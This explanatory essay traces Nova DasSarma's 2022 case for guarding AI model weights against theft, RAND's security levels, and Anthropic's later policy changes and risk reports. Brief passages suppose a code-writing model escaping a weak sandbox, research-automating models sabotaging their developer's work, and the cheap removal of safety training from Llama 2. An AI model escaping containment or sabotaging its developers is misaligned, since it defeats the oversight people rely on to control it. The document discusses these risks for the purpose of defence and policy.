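# Nova DasSarma's case for securing AI model weights, and how it fared from 2022 to 2026

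## What DasSarma argued in 2022

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A developer runs large amounts of text or other data through thousands of specialised chips, adjusts the numbers until the model performs well, and stores them in a file. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without its developer. Securing weights therefore means preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of an organisation's systems.

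AI companies, security researchers and governments disagree about how far that protection should go. They dispute whether a company can keep weights from a determined state, whether one company should commit to that standard when its competitors have not, and whether weights are what thieves take. Nova DasSarma, then lead systems architect at Anthropic, the AI company that now develops the Claude models, made an early public case for protecting weights in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. 80,000 Hours recorded the interview on 31 March 2022 and published it on 14 June.

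DasSarma came to security from infrastructure. She had studied information systems, administered computers for university research teams and worked as a data engineer. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, introduced her as responsible for Anthropic's computing systems and its information and computer security. But Jeffrey Ladish, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the write-up of a talk from February 2024, remembered that he and Ben Mann were the only members of Anthropic's security team in 2022, and that both were part time. The two accounts are compatible if security at such a new company fell partly to whoever ran the computers. DasSarma did say that she led the infrastructure side and that security was closely related to it. She also said she was not an expert in AI safety or in forecasting how AI would develop.

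### A costly file that is easy to copy

DasSarma's case starts with the cost of training. She told 80,000 Hours that training produces "an incredibly expensive asset for the size of it", since a couple of gigabytes might cost millions of dollars to make. That size was on the low side even then. The code-writing model that Salesforce had released the day before the recording had 20 billion parameters (roughly, weights). At the common two bytes each, that comes to about 40 gigabytes, which still fits on a cheap pocket drive.

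Most stolen industrial secrets need a lot of work before they are worth anything. When hackers took internal data from the chipmaker Nvidia in February 2022, DasSarma thought the loss unfortunate but limited. A thief with the designs would still need a chip factory, exceptional engineers and the software that makes the chips useful, and Nvidia would have moved on by the time all that was in place. Weights are different because the file is the finished product. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, explained in an interview excerpted in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) that the thief skips the training run and can then retrain the model to remove whatever good behaviour its developer had put in. Ladish reported that his research group had stripped the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred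 dollars.

The other half of DasSarma's case is that much AI research is dual-use, meaning it can be used for harm as well as good, so protecting it matters more as models grow more powerful. Her argument here covered code as well as weights.

DasSarma claimed less than the programme did about how much is at stake, which depends on how capable models become. The phrase "may be critical" comes from the episode's title. In its summary of the episode, 80,000 Hours said that the early spread of very capable AI could be catastrophic, perhaps even to the point of human extinction, and credited her with explaining why such models should not spread before testing. In the conversation itself, most of this came from Wiblin. DasSarma said that if only a small step separates a harmless model from a dangerous one, developers have reason to keep even the harmless one secret. She added that everyone should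 defend their models as hard as possible however AI advances, and that her own role was "more on the infrastructure end".

### Who might take the weights

DasSarma worried about individuals, cybercriminals and states. The individuals included people already inside the organisation, who might use their legitimate access to steal or leak material or to help an outside attacker. Security specialists call this the insider threat. To reduce it, she proposed keeping organisations small, checking backgrounds and making sure staff share the organisation's aims. Her example of cybercriminals was the group that had just broken into Microsoft and the login provider Okta. Ladish identified the group as Lapsus$, thought calling its members teenagers was only a slight exaggeration, and noted that they first got into Nvidia purely by manipulating people.

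States can do that too, and they can also afford zero-days. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists when an attacker uses it. Wiblin suggested to DasSarma that there was no reliable way to stop an advanced, well-funded adversary from stealing data. "I think that's kind of right," she replied, and described a recent attack on iPhones.

The attack began with a message carrying a file that the phone decompressed automatically. The compression format allowed a file to define its own patterns, and the attackers used these to build logic gates, the basic elements of a processor. They assembled the gates into a working computer inside the decompression software, and that computer delivered the malicious code. The phone's owner never had to click on anything. According to Ladish, the tool came from NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells hacking software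 to governments, and it could record sound and video and intercept messages. DasSarma thought organisations could in theory defend themselves by keeping anything sensitive off phones, or by having no phones, but few organisations of any size will accept that.

Even so, DasSarma expected the simplest approach to work most often. An attacker could befriend an employee at a party, get let into the building and plug in a USB stick. The target need not be senior, since a security guard whose phone connects to the company wifi would be enough.

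Her best-known remark comes from this part of the interview, where she said that "if we were to produce AGI in our kitchen, it would be stolen". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system able to learn and do a very wide range of tasks. The claim is narrower in context. She was talking about an extraordinarily valuable target, and she prefaced the remark with "right now". She had just mentioned exciting progress in security, and went on to hope that longer timelines would allow better systems. She called expecting valuable data in general to be stolen "a good mindset to have", but granted that it might not happen. She put the chance of theft within a year at no more than 50% for one piece of software at Hofvarpnir Studios, a nonprofit she had co-founded to supply computing power to academic safety researchers.

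Ladish explained why states don't steal everything they can. Developing a new zero-day costs millions of dollars, and each use risks exposing the flaw so that the vendor fixes it. Advanced states can therefore break into almost any target but have to choose among them, a distinction that the research organisation RAND later built into its scale of security levels.

### Why defend what a state can steal

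Wiblin asked whether developers should avoid training models whose leak would be disastrous. DasSarma partly agreed, saying that the difficulty of securing such models was one reason not to train them. But capable models are "very alluring for people to build anyways", so she thought defences were worth developing regardless. She claimed only that they could delay a leak, because a defender who notices an attack and disrupts it has "a better chance of keeping things contained longer".

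This is a better argument for defending models than for training them. If others will build dangerous models whatever Anthropic does, better security helps, but that doesn't mean a careful company should build one too, because doing so gives thieves another model to steal. DasSarma came closest to an answer later in the 80,000 Hours interview, when Wiblin raised the worry that safety-minded developers speed up AI in general. She said a US ban would not stop the research and would only drive out the people who care about safety. She also argued that safety researchers need access to large models because some effects appear only in them. At worst, she said, the work was "a harm reduction measure" that gave others time to find safer designs. Whether these reasons for careful people to work on advanced models outweigh the risk of theft depends on how long the defences last, which DasSarma did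 not estimate.

Karnofsky answered the same question from Wiblin more bluntly, saying that refusing to train made sense only if everyone in the world agreed to it forever. He was also more specific about the benefit of delay, as 80,000 Hours records. A state that must spend more, wait months and risk getting caught may end up with a model that its owner has already surpassed. That matters a good deal in a race between developers, but less if the stolen model is dangerous in its own right, since an older model can still do harm.

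### The defences and their price

Most of the measures DasSarma listed were ordinary good practice, applied strictly. She said few people should have direct access to the weights, and software should flag unusual activity, such as a request for files from Omaha when every employee is in San Francisco. Developers can encrypt old checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and move them to cold storage, where retrieval takes hours and can set off an alarm. Staff should work on identical company-owned computers with encrypted disks and restricted software. The system should also check a user's identity at every step instead of trusting anyone on the office network. She told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had an accidental advantage on this last point because its staff had started out working remotely and had no shared network to trust. She still expected physical security to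 become important and would not have been surprised to see limits on remote work.

The more attackers an organisation defends against, the harder its staff find it to collaborate and work quickly. DasSarma quoted an industry joke that the most secure system is the one nobody turns on. She described the secure rooms where people write software for the US military, which have shielding against radio signals, armed guards and a ban on outside devices. Developers there need local copies of all the documentation and software libraries that others get from the internet, and each copy might introduce a vulnerability.

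Wiblin raised a more hopeful example, the master encryption keys kept in guarded vaults. As far as either of them knew, nobody had ever stolen one. But those keys are tiny and rarely needed, while a company that sells access to a model needs its weights on working servers all day. For such services, the best DasSarma could suggest was to keep most of the system in a closed zone and pass all outside traffic through one small, carefully checked gatekeeper program.

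DasSarma also acknowledged that companies lack some of the defenses a government has. The US National Security Agency has teams inspecting the traffic in and out of its networks, and the US government can arrest intruders, which private firms cannot do, at least not directly.

### Claims that later events can test

When Wiblin asked whether anyone had ever stolen a machine-learning model, DasSarma could not think of a case offhand and added that victims would have kept quiet. She also agreed that the incentive to steal models had been weak, because outsiders could often reproduce the work and because people in the field saw data as the valuable part, much of it already public. These points are a little at odds with her view of weights as the thing worth stealing. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no thefts occurred. Ladish argued that most state attacks go undetected, since most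 of the targets in leaked National Security Agency records never appear in public reports of breaches.

DasSarma called it a hard question whether machine learning would favour attackers or defenders, but said it would probably improve security. She said researchers would gain stronger tools for finding flaws, and models might help programmers write code that is harder to break into. She expected "growing pains" along the way.

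One of those hopes concerned formal verification, a technique for proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input, not just the ones tested. In 2022 it had succeeded mostly on small systems, such as minimal operating-system cores from academic laboratories. DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that the technique was improving but would need "really significant advances" in the theory of programming languages before it became a standard tool. Her kitchen remark depended on this forecast, because she hoped developers would build verified systems if they had the time.

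She also argued that containing a model is itself a security problem. Developers were already testing code-writing models by running the code they wrote, and she thought the usual test environment had poor sandboxing, meaning isolation from the rest of the computer and the network. A model might write code that gives it abilities its developer never intended. Preventing this is similar to preventing an untrusted insider from running programs, so she expected the lessons of traditional security to apply.

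### Others who made the case

The core of the argument was at least three years old. In *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), Claire Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote that states and others would try to steal from leading AI projects with increasingly sophisticated attacks. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk; both authors worked at Open Philanthropy.) They argued that theft could let a malicious or careless group be the first to deploy very powerful AI, and could intensify races between developers, leaving less time for safety work. They noted that a project with a comfortable lead will invest more in checking its system if it trusts that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime. DasSarma did not directly make this point about races in the interview. Zabel and Muehlhauser described their view as already common among people who had studied the question for years.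 The interview drew on the same discussion. A public request for questions to put to DasSarma, posted six days before the recording, linked to their article.

They also thought it more likely than not that within ten years there would be demand for more than 25 security experts to work on catastrophic risks. By early 2024, according to Ladish, Anthropic's security team alone had grown to a few dozen people, though some of them may have taken the job for other reasons.

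Ladish and Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI governance, published a version of the case in May 2022, after DasSarma's interview was recorded but before it was released. Protecting AI companies from states was one of its main themes. Ladish worked at Anthropic at the time, so this was hardly an independent opinion. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) came out ten months after the interview, but DasSarma may not have prompted it, since Zabel and Muehlhauser had already discussed the idea with the organisation's staff in 2019.

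DasSarma appears to have made no later public statement on securing weights. 80,000 Hours' *#132 Classic episode* (2025) re-releases the same interview, and the March 2025 compilation reuses extracts from it. Google Cloud's undated speaker biography, *Nova DasSarma*, lists her as a systems lead at Anthropic whose work includes "operational security", but it does not mention weights.

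## Whether weights can be kept from states: RAND's security levels

DasSarma thought a determined state could steal almost anything, but she had no way to measure which attackers a given defence would stop. RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, published such a measure in May 2024. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and describes a level of security to match each class. It leaves companies and governments to decide which level a given model needs.

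RAND concentrated on weights partly because a file is easier to protect than a model's design, which an engineer can remember. In 2022 DasSarma had stressed how small such an expensive file was. By 2024, outside estimates put the largest models at terabytes, and a file that size is harder to copy unnoticed.

### How the scale works

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, whose models are among the most capable of their time. They used the interviews and published cases to list 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. These categories include running unauthorised code, for example through a zero-day vulnerability; human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion; and physical access, up to an armed break-in. The list also includes distillation,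 training one model on another's outputs. They included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if several experts vouched for such attacks that never became public, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge.

RAND defined five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the size of a single operation. Each class has a corresponding security level, from SL1 to SL5.

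| Attacker | Comparable to | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies and similar groups | 100 people with varied skills | A year | $10 million |
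| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

Insiders have far less money and skill than a crime syndicate, but they belong in OC3 because they already have access. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones, which roughly quantifies Ladish's point that states have to choose their targets.

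Nevo and colleagues based their security levels on experts' estimates of how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed, on a scale where 1 means a chance of up to 20% and 5 means more than 80%. They placed each defence in the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1. Planting a job candidate, in which an attacker gets its own agent hired, scores 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so a company needs to defend against it only if it is aiming for SL4 or higher. At SL4 they also add a more advanced insider threat programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity. Nine of the 38 attack vectors follow this pattern, scoring 1 for every class below OC4 but being feasible for states, although Nevo and colleagues give the number as eight in their text.

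The scores are also consistent with DasSarma's hunch that simple attacks work. Manipulating people scores 3 even for amateurs and 5 from OC3 upwards. Planting a portable device, like the USB stick in her party scenario, scores 4 from OC3 upwards.

These numbers are informed opinion, and they describe an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if reaching them would take several more attacks. OC5 operations score 5 on 20 of the 38 vectors, so an ordinary company has little chance against them, but the scores are weaker evidence about a well-defended one. Most experts scored only a minority of the vectors, and they disagreed most about OC4 and OC5, the classes that matter for DasSarma's claim. Nevo and colleagues suspected that they had underestimated the threat, because many national security experts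 told them that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks those experts knew of had never become public.

### What each level adds

SL1 requires little more than a modern cloud provider and standard precautions such as access logs and a second login step. At SL2 a company applies good security practice everywhere. It keeps weights on servers rather than laptops, tracks every copy and rewards outsiders who report flaws. SL2 does not protect against insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

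SL3 should stop insiders and criminal syndicates. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and sensitive actions may need more than one person's approval. The company also hires elite teams to attack it and puts two independent layers of security around the weights, so one failure does not expose them.

From SL4 upwards the attacker is a state, and RAND (2024) no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, guards the weights while the model runs. The company also surrounds the weights with four independent layers of security, has its security team look for zero-days, and vets its investors.

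SL4 also uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A cap of one megabit per second, for example, would let out about 20,000 words of text a second, but a one-terabyte file would take three months. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

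At SL5 the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. Someone supervises everyone who enters, and engineers mathematically verify key hardware. Software and hardware come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable supplier. There are eight independent layers of security. If a critical system breaks, staff may not connect an outside device to find the fault, even if customers have to wait.

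RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Nevo and colleagues thought the missing measures might take five years to develop and install. SL4 was closer, but it required giving up much more productivity and convenience than SL3. RAND defined an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but an SL5 system only as one that someone could "plausibly" claim would stop most of them.

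Most of the defences DasSarma named in 2022 appear in the first three levels, including restricted access, alerts for unusual activity and identity checks at every step. Her small gatekeeper program resembles SL3's copy-resistant software, which SL4 reinforces with specialised hardware. Wiblin had used guarded encryption keys as an example. Existing security modules hold such keys and answer requests without releasing them, and RAND wanted developers to build a similar device for weights. This would address the difficulty DasSarma raised, that a company needs its weights all day, but in 2024 the device was still a proposal.

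RAND's conclusion about states is close to DasSarma's, though somewhat less bleak. A company at SL4 should withstand most routine operations by even the leading states, but not the operations those states care about most. AGI, the target in her kitchen remark, would surely be such a priority. RAND's agreement with her is not fully independent, since RAND thanks Karnofsky and Heim, who had both argued for protecting weights, for contributing to the report.

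### The dispute over SL5

Some of RAND's experts believed no system could ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation. At the other extreme, some believed SL3 measures would stop everyone.

The pessimists have a strong argument when the weights are in daily use. A thief needs only one working route to them, so defenders must keep every route closed. A company with a 10% chance of losing its weights each year would have about a 41% chance of losing them within five years. Isolation gives limited protection against OC5, which scores 4, a 60% to 80% chance of success, for getting digital access to a network with no outside connection. Copies that serve customers cannot be isolated in the same way. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that an attacker of this size can also use hackers, saboteurs and human agents together for years.

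DasSarma and Karnofsky had already given the main reply, that delaying a thief and making theft more expensive is worthwhile even if the thief eventually succeeds. In RAND's classes, a company that moves from SL3 to SL4 is no longer exposed to the kind of operation that a top state can mount 100 times a year. The state must instead use one of its few top-priority operations, which raises the budget ceiling from $10 million to $1 billion. The real cost to the attacker rises by less, because states reuse tools and access they have already paid for. The reply is also weakest for the most valuable models, since a state may be willing to use a top-priority operation to steal one.

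Later designs avoid part of the problem by not offering the model to the public. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that works with AI companies, wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is written for a company whose models do most of their valuable work internally, on AI research. Such a company can train and run its models on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay inside smaller enclaves, each in a single building, and physical limits on outgoing data should stop a theft even if all other defenses fail. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge might rule out training one model across several sites.

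RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) goes further and proposes SL5 facilities that operators could build today with proven technology. These would run trained models behind devices that let data flow in only one direction. They would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The proposal qualifies the 2024 verdict but doesn't overturn it, because that verdict was firmest about models connected to the internet. The proposal is also only a design, and RAND was still calling for prototypes.

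A company would struggle to build all this alone. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the think tank IFP, Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the facilities, and US intelligence agencies would test important AI systems with real attacks every quarter. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private firm can vet its staff well enough. They also note that commercial AI chips still fall short because their makers do not design the chips' protections to withstand physical attack.

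These questions are urgent because data centres are going up now. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that they are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that security is simpler and cheaper to add at the outset. Deterrence might help where defences fall short. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders what mattered most, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first. Several of that paper's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells AI security services and could profit from their advice.

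RAND's scale has come into common use. The agenda of a workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included talks on the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3.

### Why know-how is harder to guard

Even perfectly guarded weights do not stop a rival who learns how a company trained them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extended RAND's scale to that knowledge in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026). They use "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, such as a more efficient training method. They kept the five attacker classes and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which add to the protections for weights. They list 44 attack vectors, most of them carried over from 2024. Six are specific to insights, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, getting an employee to reveal secrets in conversation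 and learning secrets from a former employee.

Weights are so large that a cap on outgoing data helps protect them, but it can't stop the leak of an insight that may be only a few sentences long. Workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A company can also keep weights on a few servers, while insights are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of everyone who needs them for their job.

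Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Such methods matter a great deal, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But the thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use the method, much as DasSarma said of the stolen Nvidia designs.

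Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2, the company informally tells only the teams that need to know. ISL3 adds formal compartments and bans personal devices for AI research. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and the company restricts foreign travel and requires staff to report relationships. It may also plant false information to trace leaks. ISL5 rules out remote work on the protected insights and adds living quarters on site.

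ISL5 also bars anyone from working in more than one of the most secret compartments. This is especially hard on AI researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts broadly agreed on the basic measures of ISL1 and ISL2. At higher levels, experts from intelligence mostly considered soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Few disputed that the strictest measures were costly and necessary against the strongest attackers, but the experts disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were valuable enough to justify working that way.

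## Whether a company should bind itself: promises and results

RAND described what each security level protects against, but left companies and governments to choose the level. Anthropic tried to make that choice in advance and in public. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued in September 2023, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy is voluntary and Anthropic's board can change it, so the promise depends on whether the company is willing to keep it when doing so becomes expensive.

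### Which thieves the promise covered

The policy began as a set of if-then rules. Anthropic would test its models for certain dangerous abilities, and a model that had one would need a stronger set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The third level, ASL-3, was meant for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons of mass destruction. In the 2023 version, Anthropic aimed to make non-state attackers unlikely to steal such a model and to make theft significantly expensive for states. DasSarma and Karnofsky made a similar case for defences that a state can eventually beat.

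Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, replaced most of the detailed security requirements with outcomes that the safeguards had to achieve, and it clarified which attackers they had to stop. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), ASL-3 should protect weights from activist hackers, organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that attack widely without singling anyone out. It does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or the ten or so non-state groups with comparable means. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that an ASL-3 model would add little to the harm those attackers can already do. DasSarma had wanted the strongest possible defences for every model.

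If Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 standard for a model that required it, the company could use a temporary substitute that gave the same assurance, such as an isolated network. If that failed, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) introduced a separate threshold for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Such a model would need at least ASL-4 security, the next level up, which would protect it from state-level thieves. Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would involve.

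### The change on insiders

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes version 2.2 as a minor revision to a footnote. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats ASL-3 must protect against. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic defined these as anyone, regardless of skill, who has access to the systems that process weights or can request it even temporarily. ASL-3 therefore still had to protect against employees, but only those least able to steal the model.

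Anthropic explains the change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past the safeguards, than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For models that automate research, its main worry was that the model would sabotage the company's work, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights.

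The argument about weapons doesn't account for an employee posting the weights online. That would give them to everyone at once, and Anthropic couldn't undo the leak the way it can fix a jailbreak. The timing of the change also looked bad. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, complained that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so after the change a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

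Anthropic did plan measures against these insiders, though. The ASL-3 plans it published in October 2024 included ending permanent high-level access to weights and making staff justify each request and get a colleague's approval. It also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders and to sweep its offices for hidden listening devices.

Anthropic expected ASL-3 to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees, counting work adjacent to security. At a company of 1,000, that would be 50 to 100 people, compared with the two part-timers Ladish remembered from 2022 and the few dozen in early 2024. AI companies have also looked to intelligence agencies for expertise. In June 2024, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, to its board.

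### Slowing the file down

The controls that Anthropic announced with ASL-3 include a cap on the rate of outgoing data, the measure that had divided RAND's experts. A two-gigabyte model, about the size DasSarma mentioned in 2022, is 16,000 megabits (a byte is eight bits), so it would take 160 seconds to send out under a limit of 100 megabits a second. A two-terabyte model is a thousand times larger and would take about 44 hours. With a limit of one megabit a second, the larger model would take about 185 days.

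These speeds are only illustrative, but the larger file size is realistic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the company's weights as "multi-terabyte" and says the limit is meant to make theft slower and easier to detect.

Slowing a thief helps only if someone notices the theft in time. If copying the weights took 44 hours, a thief who started on Friday evening would finish on Sunday afternoon, while a copy that took 185 days would give the company's monitoring far more chances to detect it. The limit also has to apply to all routes combined, because 100 routes at one megabit per second each are as fast as one route at 100. Exceptions to the limit are another weakness, because a company that serves millions of customers sends out data constantly and must copy its weights whenever it starts using a new data centre. A skilled attacker would try to disguise the theft as that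 kind of traffic, and an employee who walks out with a drive avoids the network altogether.

### From promises to recommendations

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help well-resourced groups develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could dramatically accelerate research.

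Anthropic's own plan for research-accelerating models is looser and sets no security level for the company to reach. Anthropic says it will fund "moonshot" research into defences against the best-resourced attackers, and it had launched those projects by April. It also says it will log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and it kept that sentence in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

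Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem: the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses development to build safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. DasSarma had made a similar point about a US ban on AI research.

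This reasoning is more convincing about pausing than about security. A company's rivals can build what it chose not to build during a pause, but securing its weights keeps that model from thieves whatever its rivals do. However, a rival may leave an equally good model poorly guarded, and thieves can then steal that one instead. The careful company will have given up a lot of productivity for SL4 and done little for the world. Anthropic's argument therefore applies to weights more strongly when the competition is close. A company with a clear lead has the model most worth stealing, so good security at other companies can't make up for weak security at its own.

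Anthropic partly accepts this in an appendix on competitors. If it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. But neither commitment applies when several developers are close in capability and at least one is poorly protected, which is when a binding promise would hurt the company most. In that case Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

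The older promise also had an exception. A footnote in version 2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic was open about the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. But version 2 still started from a rule, while version 3 starts from goals, which Anthropic publishes in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and grades itself against. Anthropic hopes that public goals will still push it to do difficult work, and says it will try not to weaken them merely because it cannot meet them. Critics of the May 2025 change would doubt that. However, a firm promise doesn't protect anyone either if the company quietly rewrites it when it becomes difficult to keep.

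Anthropic's main competitors had already made their commitments depend on what other companies did. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. It directed such recommendations at the industry as a whole and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set no RAND level, but it required security controls for models with "high" capability, and safeguards even during development for those with "critical" capability. OpenAI could relax these requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it had to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

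### What Anthropic has built

In place of hard commitments, version 3 requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. In the February report, Anthropic described ten notable security controls, several of which closely match DasSarma's 2022 list. A second employee must now approve each request for access to the weights, and employees' devices run only pre-approved programs. Anthropic rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even when the login details are valid, so it should block the stray request from Omaha in DasSarma's example. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, so stolen credentials soon stop working.

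In the same report, Anthropic leaves sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new zero-day attacks out of scope. It admits that stopping them would take more investment than it has made so far. In version 2.2, it left out targeted state attacks because the models would not add much to what states could already do, but by 2026 the exclusion also reflected what the company could manage.

Anthropic published its second risk report in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, the company again left attacks by states out of scope and added that no frontier developer can currently stop them. It also expects securing the weights to get harder. Anthropic keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more ways in. It also thinks AI is improving faster than defences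 are, a less hopeful view than DasSarma's in 2022. And as the company checks its customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

Outsiders cannot fully check any of this. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic listed the same ten controls but blacked out caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The reports still won over the commentator thezvi, who had doubted their value. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he found that Anthropic disclosed a lot it did not have to, some of it alarming. His approval assumes that the company is not silently leaving out the worst.

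### Below SL4 at the threshold

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both at or just below SL3, citing security reviews and two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the newspaper's interviews with two former US officials. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at SL3, well below what defending against China would require. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security did not match how they talk about risk. She thought they could do much more and that someone should make them.

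Anthropic disputed the assessment because RAND had no access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise rating, since an outside reviewer can miss both working defences and holes. But it matters mostly for whether Anthropic fully meets SL3. The company says it cannot stop the most capable state attackers, and its exclusion of insiders with access to weights makes a rating just below SL3 plausible. OpenAI's position is harder to judge without a comparable admission, but CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* gives some outside evidence of weakness, since researchers from a small Indian firm broke into the company.

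The rating came less than a month after Anthropic said, in an amended securities filing on 10 November, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, the one most relevant here. Version 3.4 defines this as observing or expecting AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by nine, a year at double the rate would be equivalent to multiplying it by 81. Anthropic based its finding on its overall pace and the models it expects to build, and did not claim that its current models had shown such a speed-up.

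Anthropic has reached the point at which it recommends roughly SL4 for the industry, while its own security is around SL3. This does not break its current policy, which no longer promises SL4. Version 2.2 of the policy required, at a minimum, security against states for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Because that threshold depended on what a model could do, Anthropic might have argued that no existing model had crossed it, but it would have had to make that argument before continuing. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold mainly obliges Anthropic to get an outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and has significant redactions.

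The competitor commitments probably don't help either. OpenAI seems too close for Anthropic to claim clear evidence of a lead, and too poorly protected to count as a competitor with strong safeguards. Anthropic's appendix leaves this situation open. The situation supports Anthropic's claim that one company cannot fix the problem alone, but also Neuberger's conclusion that governments should require better security.

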